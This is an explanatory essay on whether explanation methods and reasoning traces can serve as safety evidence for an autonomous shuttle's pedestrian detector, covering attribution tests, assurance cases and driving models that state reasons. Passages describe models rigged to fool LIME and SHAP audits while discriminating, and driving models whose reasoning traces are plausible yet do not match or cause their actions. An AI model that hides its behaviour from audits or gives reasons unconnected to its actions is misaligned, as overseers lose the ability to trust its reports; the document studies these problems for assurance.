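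Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. The tester removes the highest-ranked features first, and the score should fall quickly if the ranking is right. For detector A, removing the marking first takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0, while removing the body shape first takes it from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0. The faster fall supports ranking the marking first. An insertion test adds the highest-ranked features first to an empty image, and the score should rise quickly. Testers summarise each test by the area under its score curve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an advantage that neither test needs people to label the right answer.

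A weakness of this test is that its result can depend on what replaces the removed part of the image. If the tester covers the stripes with a grey rectangle, the score may fall because the marking is gone or because the network was never trained on roads with grey rectangles on them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the choice of replacement. A developer could therefore pick the replacement that makes a favoured method look best.

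Recent methods also make high scores less informative. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents attributions optimised directly for the insertion and deletion scores. It tests them on 1,000 images, altered in two ways because the scores are known to depend on such settings. A method built to score well on a test usually will, so its score is weaker evidence that its maps are faithful more broadly.

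*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion score too, and then examined the network's internal computation, which neither score constrains. A high insertion score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the output, but the network may compute that output differently from how it did on the full image. This matters to a certifier who wants to predict how the detector will behave on new images, because the two computations may fail in different conditions.

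### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose correct explanation they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses models that follow set formulas and derives the correct attributions from those formulas. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* defines the correct explanation as the change in the output when someone alters part of the input. Failure on such a model shows that an explanation method is flawed, but a method that passes might still fail on a network with millions of parameters.

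Even when the correct explanation is built into a test, it depends on definitions. *XAI-Units* calculates its correct attributions relative to a baseline, so a different baseline would change them. A deeper problem arises with features that help a model but carry no information about the target. For example, a detector might use the brightness of the sky to correct for exposure and so judge a dark coat more accurately. The sky's brightness isn't evidence of a pedestrian, but it affects the detector's score. An explanation should therefore highlight the sky if the engineer wants to know what the model uses, but not if the engineer wants to know what indicates a pedestrian.

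### Limits that better software cannot remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score from a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

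Detectors A, B and C show how this can happen. Someone who knows only the attributions 0.35 and 0.55 cannot tell whether the detector would find a pedestrian away from a crossing. The theorem means that a developer who relies on SHAP for a particular conclusion needs separate evidence that SHAP supports that kind of conclusion for that kind of model. Attributions can still be informative, because the theorem describes the worst case and the models people actually train may not be that bad. The paper's alternative is to state the question precisely and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For the shuttle, an engineer could erase the stripes from a thousand images of people on crossings and count how many of the people the detector misses.

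Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features that rise and fall together can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that two closely linked features are equally likely to rank in either order. If pedestrians and stripes almost always appear together in the training images, retraining could therefore reverse their ranking while the test accuracy stays the same. The three are independent researchers and the work is recent, although they report checking 305 theorems by computer. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which should give a steadier ranking, but a certifier needs to know about the one network installed in the shuttle.

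### Explanations that someone has rigged

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can deliberately make an explanation method give misleading results. LIME and SHAP both alter an input many times, record the model's outputs and fit a simple formula to them. Many of the altered inputs look unlike real data. The team built models that detected these artificial inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them, while discriminating on real ones.

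They tested the idea on three datasets from criminal justice and lending, with hidden models that decided purely by race or gender. LIME ranked an irrelevant decoy feature first for every test case on two datasets and for almost every case on the third. SHAP was harder to fool but still ranked the decoy first in most cases. Deceiving SHAP also had a drawback, because the disguised models no longer matched the original ones on some real inputs.

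Slack and colleagues left gradient methods for later work, though they cite researchers who had altered saliency maps by changing an image in ways people cannot see. A certifier should therefore be cautious about explanations that a manufacturer computes for its own system. The weakness matters even when nobody is cheating, because an ordinary detector is not trained on photographs with missing patches, and its response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real pedestrians.

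### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her objection: post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, and they present correlations rather than the original computation. Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

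The failed tests support her distrust of post-hoc explanations, but whether an interpretable model can be used instead depends on the task. In the ventilator example, inputs such as age and depth of breath mean something to a clinician, so a short formula built from them is readable. A high-definition camera image has about two million pixels, and none means anything alone, because the same pixel may show a leg in one image and asphalt in the next. A formula with two million weights could be inspected, but nobody could follow it, and it would be a poor detector.

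Some researchers try to make the image network itself easier to follow. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network designed to show how much each patch of an image contributed to the classification. Randomising the network's weights substantially changed these contribution maps, so it passed the test that Guided Backpropagation failed. The design shows more clearly which patches mattered, but it doesn't show what the network recognised in them.

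A more common compromise keeps the neural network but has it produce output that people can read. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard design for automated vehicles, in which the perception network turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene and passes this to the planning software. If a vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, an investigator knows that the fault lies in perception. Finding out why the network missed the pedestrian still requires post-hoc methods or further tests.

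*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the drawback of this design, which is that errors in one module pass to the next and can build up. An end-to-end system learns to go from sensor data straight to driving commands, so training can tune every stage for the final task, but the system is harder to explain. Developers can train it to produce a labelled map of the scene or a description in words as well, but the driving commands need not depend on either. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the list that the shuttle's braking software reads, the shuttle will not brake for her, whereas deleting her from a map that an end-to-end system only displays would not change how it drives.

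## Driving and robot models that state their reasons in words

A driving model can also produce sentences without using them to drive. A vision-language-action model is a single model that takes in camera images and text and outputs driving or robot actions. Many of these models also generate a reasoning trace, text that describes what the model saw, what it will do and why. If the shuttle ran on such a model, its log might contain "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". A supervisor can understand that quickly, but the pedestrian may not be the reason the shuttle slowed down.

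### From images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA has documented one such driving model in detail. As *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes it, the model of that name works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion also becomes tokens.
2. A language model generates the trace piece by piece, using the images, the motion and the words so far.
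3. A smaller network takes the language model's internal state and produces a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. It starts from random numbers and refines them into an acceleration and a curvature for each point.

In NVIDIA's timing test, this took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate the trace. The third step matters most for explanation because the smaller network receives information from both the trace and the images, so it could plan the whole path from the images without using the trace.

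AutoVLA, another driving model from 2025, generates a longer chain of reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for short movements, so it has no separate path network. When it generates the movements, it can still use the images as well as the words.

### Where the reasons come from

The model learns to write traces from examples. NVIDIA's developers found that earlier datasets contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and reasons that appeared only later in the video. For their own dataset of 700,000 video segments, they chose moments when the driver made a clear decision, usually half a second before the car changed its behaviour. An annotator first watches the two seconds before that moment and marks anything that could affect the decision, such as a stopped car ahead. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks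 the decision from a fixed list, and writes a trace that uses only the causes already marked.

The developers consider it essential for people to check about 10% of the data. AI models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded the labels, and its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time.

The annotators write down the reason a sensible observer would give for the driver's actions, without knowing what the driver was thinking, and the model learns to give reasons of the same kind. Its reasoning traces will therefore tend to sound plausible whether or not they match what determines its path.

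### Rewarding agreement between words and path

After learning from these examples, the model could still write one thing and do another. At a stop sign, its trace described stopping and then accelerating, but its path stopped halfway and never moved on. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training favours those that score best. They scored three things:

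- **Reasoning:** another AI model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace.
- **Agreement:** software converts the path into simple movements such as "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour described in the trace. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality:** the path scores better if it is close to the human driver's, smooth and free of collisions.

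They reported these results for a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward added | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Agreement reward also added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety reward also added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the developers rewarded only the reasoning, the traces were graded much higher but matched the model's path less often. A certifier who saw only the grades would have thought the explanations had improved. Rewarding agreement between the trace and the path corrected much of the mismatch, though about one trace in six still did not match. But the model receives that reward whether its words steer the path or only predict a path it would have taken anyway.

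Reinforcement learning may not always improve a model's reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applied it to a leading driving model and found a tension between driving performance and reasoning quality. The paper proposes training directly for faithfulness.

NVIDIA also reports that reasoning improves driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six paths predicted by Alpamayo-R1 was about 12% closer to the human driver's than the best of six from a version that outputs only a path. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so that difference may be chance. These gains suggest that learning to give reasons helps the model drive, but the words in a particular trace may not affect the path, because the training may simply have taught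 the model to pick out what matters in a scene.

### Plausible, in agreement, or a cause

Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. For the shuttle's trace about the pedestrian, they are:

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A person looking at the image would accept the reason | Ask people, or compare the trace with a reference |
| Agrees with the action | The shuttle does slow down | Compare the words with the path |
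| Caused the action | With different words, the shuttle would have driven differently | Change the words, keep the images and recompute the path |

A reasoning trace can be plausible and match the vehicle's action without having caused it. For example, the model may use one computation to write that it is braking for a pedestrian and another to brake. If both respond to the pedestrian, the trace gives the right cause and could still help an accident investigator. But in fog or an unusual scene, the two computations may respond to different things, and the trace would then be wrong about the braking. To check whether the trace gives the right cause, a tester has to remove the pedestrian from the image and see whether both the words and the planned path change.

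*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, proposes testing the models by editing their reasoning traces. Deleting a critical object from the trace should change the vehicle's path predictably, while altering irrelevant words should leave the path the same.

### Changing the words

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at KAIST, a South Korean university, on the driving models AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and ORION. They kept the images fixed, replaced each model's trace with an altered one, and recomputed the path. For example, they changed a trace about nudging left around a truck on the right into one about nudging right around a truck on the left.

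Even a paraphrase can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted that effect. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the reasoning trace moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%, but deleting the trace or replacing it with a row of dots had an effect of about 16%. Those two models seem to need some text before they produce a path, but the meaning of that text seems to matter little. In Alpamayo-R1, one way of changing the meaning had an effect of about 15%, and two others had effects of about 3% or less.

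If changing the trace has little effect on the driving, that is not necessarily dangerous. When the image shows a pedestrian and a tester has changed the trace to "the path is clear", the shuttle should still brake. Braking in this case is evidence that the trace is a poor explanation of the driving, not that the driving is unsafe.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning trace with contradictory ones, and the path did not change at all. They tested only one scene, so the KAIST average over 349 driving events, which suggests that the words have some effect, is better evidence. They also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path accuracy (−0.1), and the model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. However, 13 models are too few to rule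 out a moderate correlation.

### Comparing left with right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unaltered traces matched the path. For every trace that described a move left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model | Traces that matched the path | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, second dataset | 59 of 121 | 49% |
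| Alpamayo-1.5, second dataset | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA's words usually match its path but hardly influence it, possibly because the model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could determine both the words and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's words influence its path more, but the direction it states predicts the path no better than chance.

The Alpamayo figures may overstate how often the model contradicts itself. A car that nudges right on a road that bends left will still end up on the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested had learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't show whether NVIDIA's agreement reward works. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning but scored no better.

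### Removing things from the image

To test whether traces depend on what is in the scene, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object cited in a trace as the reason. They did this for 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new traces never treated the erased object as still present, but the new path did not always match the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

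*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) had a less encouraging result with vision-language models, which interpret images and text. It masked either the object that caused an accident or an irrelevant one, and counted how often driving decisions changed. People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was masked, but most of the models changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

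The two results are compatible because the KAIST team erased objects that the model had already mentioned. A model can describe those objects correctly and still overlook a more important one. For the shuttle, a tester should therefore also erase pedestrians who do not appear in the trace.

### A robot that follows its words

Stated reasoning can have a much larger effect on what robots do. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that generates a chain of reasoning before it moves a simulated robot. The experimenters swapped the objects named in the robot's instruction, which made the robot fail more often. They then kept the altered instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model had produced for the correct one, which recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

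The experimenters found that corrupted reasoning did the most harm in tasks where only language determines the goal, which may explain the contrast with driving. A camera image of a table does not show which object the robot should pick up, whereas an image of a road, together with the car's speed, largely determines where the car should go. The influence of the words is also a risk, because wrong reasoning made the robot act wrongly.

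### When the picture degrades

A trace that does not cause the path might still give a useful warning if it changes whenever the path goes wrong. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo-R1. They made eight degraded versions of each of 1,996 driving clips, four with different strengths of image noise and one each with darkness, excess brightness, light fog and heavy fog. They compared the trace and path for each degraded clip with those for the clean one, and counted a trace as changed if even one word differed.

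When the trace changed, the path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the trace stayed the same. Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at the path's 64 points, so the typical gap at one point is about an eighth as large. Priyadershi and Frtunikj classed a deviation above 5 m as unsafe, which is a typical gap of only about 0.6 m. They did not test in simulation whether the car would have hit anything.

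Four of the eight conditions show the pattern:

| Condition | Traces that changed | Paths that moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Weakest noise | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Strongest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The correlation between trace changes and average path deviation was 0.99 across all eight conditions, but the correlation across individual clips was only 0.53. Harsher conditions disturb more traces and more paths, so the averages rise together even though in many clips only one of the two changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational because the words and the path may both depend on the same degraded view of the scene.

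Treating a changed trace as an alarm detected 65% of the unsafe deviations and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. An unchanged trace is therefore about 2.5 times as likely when the deviation is small as when it is unsafe, which makes it modest evidence of safety. When the trace did not change, the path still moved by more than 5 m in about 23% of cases.

Priyadershi and colleagues later reported a less favourable figure in their study that also tried SHAP. They altered the clips at several strengths and compared the action, object and reason given in each trace. In the 19,461 altered cases with the largest path deviations, at least one of the three changed only 48.4% of the time. In the other 10,000 or so, all three stayed the same despite the large change in path.

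The 0.99 and the 48.4% can both be right because the first compares whole conditions and the second counts individual cases. The 0.99 suggests that a certifier could use trace changes to rank conditions by difficulty, for example when deciding whether the shuttle should run in heavy fog, but the traces aren't necessary for this because the same test measures path deviations directly. The 48.4% means that an alarm in a moving vehicle would miss about half of the largest deviations if it relied on trace changes.

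Only NVIDIA employees worked on these two studies, and both used NVIDIA's driving data and an NVIDIA model. The company has an interest in showing that its traces are useful, so the 0.99 figure needs independent confirmation. The 48.4% figure is easier to accept because it goes against that interest.

A real vehicle would also have no clean image to compare against. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next instead, but they have not yet tested this. In one of their noisy clips, a trace about keeping distance from the car ahead became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The wording was as confident as before, so a supervisor watching ten shuttles would have had no reason to look at that one.

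## How an assurance case uses explanations as evidence

A heat map or a reasoning trace becomes evidence only when a developer argues that it supports a particular claim. Its value depends on the claim. For example, a heat map might reveal little about whether an autonomous shuttle is safe but still help to show that the developers were right to remove a bad batch of training images.

### Where explanations enter the argument

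AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process from the University of York with six stages, each with its own reusable argument pattern. The SMIRK team used it to build their safety case. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate AMLAS with a road-sign detector. They start from the vehicle rather than the network because how dangerous a mistake is depends on how the vehicle responds. For example, a detector might recognise a sign meant only for cars leaving a motorway but get its location wrong, causing the car to stop on the main carriageway.

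Developers work through the stages as they build the network, and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The last column below mostly follows *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), which matches explanation methods to the phases of development.

| AMLAS stage | What the shuttle's developers argue | Explanations that could help |
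|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | They know which of the shuttle's safety requirements depend on the detector | Few, since there is no network yet |
| 2. Requirements | The detector's targets, such as its miss rate, capture those safety requirements | Few, for the same reason |
| 3. Data management | The images are accurate, balanced and relevant to the campus | Typical examples that summarise a large set of images |
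| 4. Model learning | The training produced a suitable network | The training images that contributed most to a particular mistake |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on new images | Feature rankings and counterfactuals |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets the safety requirements inside the working shuttle | Local explanations for the people who operate it |

Jia and colleagues tried several of these methods on a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The safety requirement was a timely prediction, because doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.92 and the best of the easily interpretable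 models scored 0.83. The team chose the network and relied on post-hoc explanations to justify it.

The team first used an explanation to decide which patients to train on. They trained one network with patients whose tube had to go back in within 48 hours, and another without them. They then picked a patient for whom the two networks disagreed and calculated which training examples had worsened the prediction most. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had gone back in, so the team left this group out. But if such patients made up a fifth of the training set, about three would appear among the 15 by chance. The team also found that more of the group's most influential members worsened the prediction than improved it, but they still tested this on only one patient.

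To show that the network relied on medically sensible inputs, they averaged importance scores over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation and the oxygen setting scored highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as clinicians would expect. If the scores are faithful, this is good evidence that the network does not rely on age or gender, though it could still combine the right inputs badly.

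To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one patient. The smallest change they found that reversed the prediction altered five of the 25 inputs, which suggests that a single faulty reading would not have reversed it. Their search could have missed a smaller change, and they acknowledge that they would have to examine many more patients.

Jia and colleagues split each of the safety argument's claims about sensible inputs and robustness into two parts, that the explanation method was a reasonable choice and that its results were favourable. A certifier should examine the choice of method at least as closely as the results, because favourable results from an unfaithful method provide no evidence. Jia and colleagues did not think explanations could help show that the software runs the network correctly, and they expected that clinical trials would often still be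 necessary. They concluded that explanations are valuable for assurance but not sufficient.

### Choosing the right explanation

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out how developers can justify their choice of explanation. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers support it by arguing that they chose the right explanation method and format, and that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting. A method is right if it gives the kind of understanding the audience needs and is faithful enough to the model.

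For the shuttle, these conditions lead to different explanations for different people:

| Condition | Supervisor in the control room | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A faithful local explanation of one stop | A faithful global account of what the detector relies on |
| Format | A short phrase or an outlined object | A report with measurements and known limits |
| Time | Within a few seconds | Before the shuttle carries passengers |
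| Setting | On the screen that shows the shuttle | In the assurance case, with the means to repeat the analysis |
| Audience | Someone trained to supervise shuttles, not to analyse networks | Someone able to judge the explanation method |

Ward and Habli's own example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Neither network is itself explained, but the map is a faithful account of the system's logic because the second network works from it. The shuttle's list of objects is likewise faithful because the braking software reads it.

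A system can meet all these conditions and still be dangerous, because the top claim is about interpretability, not safety. For example, a clinician might understand how the eye system works even though it gives wrong diagnoses. Its developers would have to link the claim to safety, perhaps by showing that clinicians who see the map notice more of the wrong diagnoses.

Ward and Habli also cite research showing that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead people. Such explanations may not capture causes, several very different ones may score equally well, and a small change to the input can alter them greatly. A certifier who receives one heat map with a high fidelity score therefore can't tell how many other maps would have scored as well but highlighted different parts of the input.

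### Who checks that the explanation is correct

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who knew about both explanation methods and the certification of AI. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviews therefore show what some experienced people think, but not how common each view is.

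The experts had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand data better. Other projects failed because the intended audience couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because nobody had the expertise to verify a suspicious correlation. Many practitioners used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability.

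The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to matter little, either because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because explanation methods can never be robust and complete enough for complex applications. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that any method that exposes dangerous defects early should be part of certification, as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and other methods. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

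Neither group would accept an explanation as an assurance of safety, so their views are closer than they seem. The second group values what explanations contribute during development. A certifier could credit a developer for searching carefully for faults without accepting that any particular heat map is accurate.

Two of the experts pointed out a more basic problem. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of the standards, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. A manufacturer could always falsify a test report, but even an honest one may unknowingly submit a false explanation. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers could examine how manufacturers produced them, which would take expertise in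 both AI and explanation methods.

### Scoring methods against the standards

A certifier can check more easily whether an explanation is at least of the right type. In a 2026 study at NVIDIA, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and three ISO documents on road-vehicle safety, and divided them among seven stages of a vehicle's development and use. They scored six methods: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals, reasoning traces, structural causal models and causal tracing.

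They scored only the type of output, not its quality. A method receives 2 points if its output inherently contains what the criterion calls for, 1 point if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points:

- a directed chain from cause to effect
- the size of the effect
- control for other factors that could explain the link
- a list of triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour without any part having broken.

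The structural causal model scored 8. Counterfactuals scored 3, the best result among the four non-causal methods. The gap is the difference as a share of the maximum:

gap = (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. Three stages qualified:

| Stage | Criteria | Gap in favour of causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
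| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |
| Safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring | 7 in total | None at any of the three |
| Model development | 1 | None, since reasoning traces scored higher |

The same three stages qualify at any threshold up to 50%, and lowering any single score by one step still leaves them above 30%.

Much of this result follows from the team's decision that, where a standard requires a chain of cause and effect, they would read it in Pearl's strict sense, as a claim about interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria that favour particular methods less. Under their reading, a method that outputs a diagram of causes is almost certain to do best wherever the criteria require such a diagram.

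A diagram receives full marks even if its arrows are wrong. The team's own causal model missed four of the seven image alterations at the strictest threshold, and their diagnoses were no better than guessing. They scored the methods themselves, but plan to bring in outside raters. They tried only three of the six methods in practice, on a single driving model.

The scoring could still help a certifier reject unsuitable evidence. If the shuttle's developers offered a SHAP ranking as proof that low sun causes missed pedestrians, the certifier could reject it without checking the numbers. A causal diagram would pass this check, but the certifier would then have to verify its arrows. Priyadershi and colleagues agree that a method of the wrong type can still help investigators find likely causes.

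### A claim about crosswalk markings

Suppose the shuttle's developers want to claim that the detector does not depend on crosswalk markings. This would support the broader claim that the detector finds pedestrians in time, because people also cross the campus roads where there are no markings. To make the narrower claim measurable, the developers restate it to say that the detector would still find at least 99% of the people it finds on marked crossings if the markings were missing.

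They offer three kinds of evidence. For each, they also record a defeater, a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

| Evidence | Defeater | How the developers could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| They erase the markings from 1,000 images, and the detector still finds the people | The erased patches may look so unlike real roads that the result doesn't carry over | Photograph people on a real road before and after a crew paints a crossing |
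| The detector misses no more people away from crossings than on them | The people away from crossings may be easier to see, for instance because more of them were photographed by day | Compare images with similar light, distance and clothing |
| Heat maps give the markings little weight | The maps may be unfaithful, or a small contribution may still decide whether the score reaches the braking threshold | Check the maps against the results of erasing the markings |

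Another defeater, which applies to all the evidence, is that the developers may have retrained the detector since they collected that evidence. If so, they would have to repeat the work on the installed version.

The strongest evidence comes from erasing the road markings from the images. If the detector still finds all 1,000 people, the formula for failure-free driving gives 95% confidence that the share of people it would lose without the markings is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, well within the limit of 1%. This assumes that the images represent the campus and that an edited image is a fair substitute for a photograph of an unmarked road.

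Under the approach Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe in *Assurance 2.0*, developers would state these two assumptions as claims in the argument, each with its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that each step be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and accept that this can require more evidence. An inductive step leaves some doubt about whether the conclusion follows, and making the step deductive moves that doubt into the premises, where a critic can find and dispute it.

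A more serious defeater of the broader claim is that the detector may ignore the markings but rely on the lowered kerbs, signs or street lamps that usually accompany them. The claim about markings would then be true, but the detector could still miss people on an ordinary stretch of road. Erasing the markings wouldn't reveal this, because the kerbs and lamps stay in the image, but a heat map might reveal it by highlighting a kerb. So although the heat maps add little to the developers' written claim, they may expose another claim that the developers forgot to include.

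### From tested to untested conditions

The main argument for treating explanations as evidence has four premises:

1. A safety claim covers conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Tests sample only some conditions.
3. A true account of how the system works supports conclusions about the others.
4. Present explanation methods supply such an account.

If all four are true, explanations can support claims that testing alone cannot.

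Safety claims cover more than the tests do. The claim for the shuttle covers every future trip on the campus, including trips in weather that hasn't happened yet.

Tests only sample the possible conditions, but a random sample of campus trips supports a claim about the average campus trip even if nobody knows how the detector works. The problem is conditions that are rare in the sample or missing from it, such as people in carnival costumes, and conditions that change after the test.

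Conventional testing already relies on the third premise. One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed used the term "uniformity hypothesis" for the assumption that one test can represent a whole class of similar inputs. For example, if a line in the shuttle's braking software checks whether a collision is less than four seconds away, a test at three seconds also shows what will happen at 2.9 seconds, because the code treats both values alike. The expert noted that such classes are hard to find for a learned model. A network may respond differently to two photographs that look the same to a person.

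An incomplete explanation is more useful for predicting failure than success. If engineers learn that the detector relies on the shape of walking legs, they have good reason to expect trouble with wheelchairs and long coats. To conclude that it will work in fog, they would also need to know that the legs stay visible enough and that nothing else in the scene can override them. The third premise is therefore sound when the explanation is complete, but a partial explanation is mostly evidence of where the detector may fail.

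The fourth premise is the weakest, as the failures of SHAP and of the NVIDIA team's causal model suggest. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the behaviour of critical components must be thoroughly understood, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Most experts in the interview study also thought that complete explanations of whole models were out of reach, though some had hopes for newer methods, including ones that try to trace a network's exact computations.

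With current methods, engineers can erase the road markings to test whether the detector depends on that one cue in images like those they tested. The result gives them some basis for predicting how the detector will behave elsewhere, for example on a campus road where the paint has worn away, but they have to repeat the test for every cue that might matter.

A sceptic could object that explanations only suggest further tests. This seems right for a heat map that leads to a specific, practical test. If the heat map highlights a kerb, for example, an engineer can erase the kerbs from a thousand images and test the system on them, and the assurance case needs only the result.

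The objection is less convincing when a search finds nothing. Suppose the developers train ten copies of the detector, each with a different planted fault, and their explanation method exposes nine of the faults. If the same method finds no fault in the real detector, this is some evidence that the detector has no fault of that kind. Individual tests can't easily replace this evidence, because each test covers only a cue that someone has already thought of. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the planted faults resemble those that arise by accident.

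An explanation can also extend a test result to untested conditions. If the developers erased markings only from daytime images, the result applies at night only if they have reason to believe that the detector works the same way in the dark. Successful daytime tests alone cannot give them that reason, but an explanation of the detector's mechanism could.

### Arguments that need no explanation

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by not relying on the neural network for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "dependability" approach, in which engineers place as little trust as possible in learned components and surround them with simpler systems called guards. Some guards contain only conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly. Explanations would help with the alternative approach, which is to try to make the learned component itself trustworthy.

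For the shuttle, the guard could be a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object in the path, with a short program that applies the brakes. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels 5.6 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it stops in:

5.6² / (2 × 3) ≈ 5.2 m

A delay of half a second before the brakes act adds 2.8 m to the stopping distance, so the scanner has to detect every solid object within about 8 m. The developers argue that the scanner detects such objects, that the program always brakes for them and that the brakes work. They can support each claim with conventional tests and traced requirements. The neural network can make the ride smoother by slowing the shuttle earlier, but the argument that the shuttle will stop in time doesn't depend on it.

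The argument covers only objects that are already in the path. A child standing two metres to the side may run in front of the shuttle when it is too close to stop. If the guard braked for every solid object near the road, the shuttle would stop for every tree. To avoid this, the guard has to distinguish the child from the tree, the task that required a neural network in the first place. The problem grows with speed. With the same brakes and delay, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h would need about 39 m to stop, which leaves far more time for someone to step into the path.

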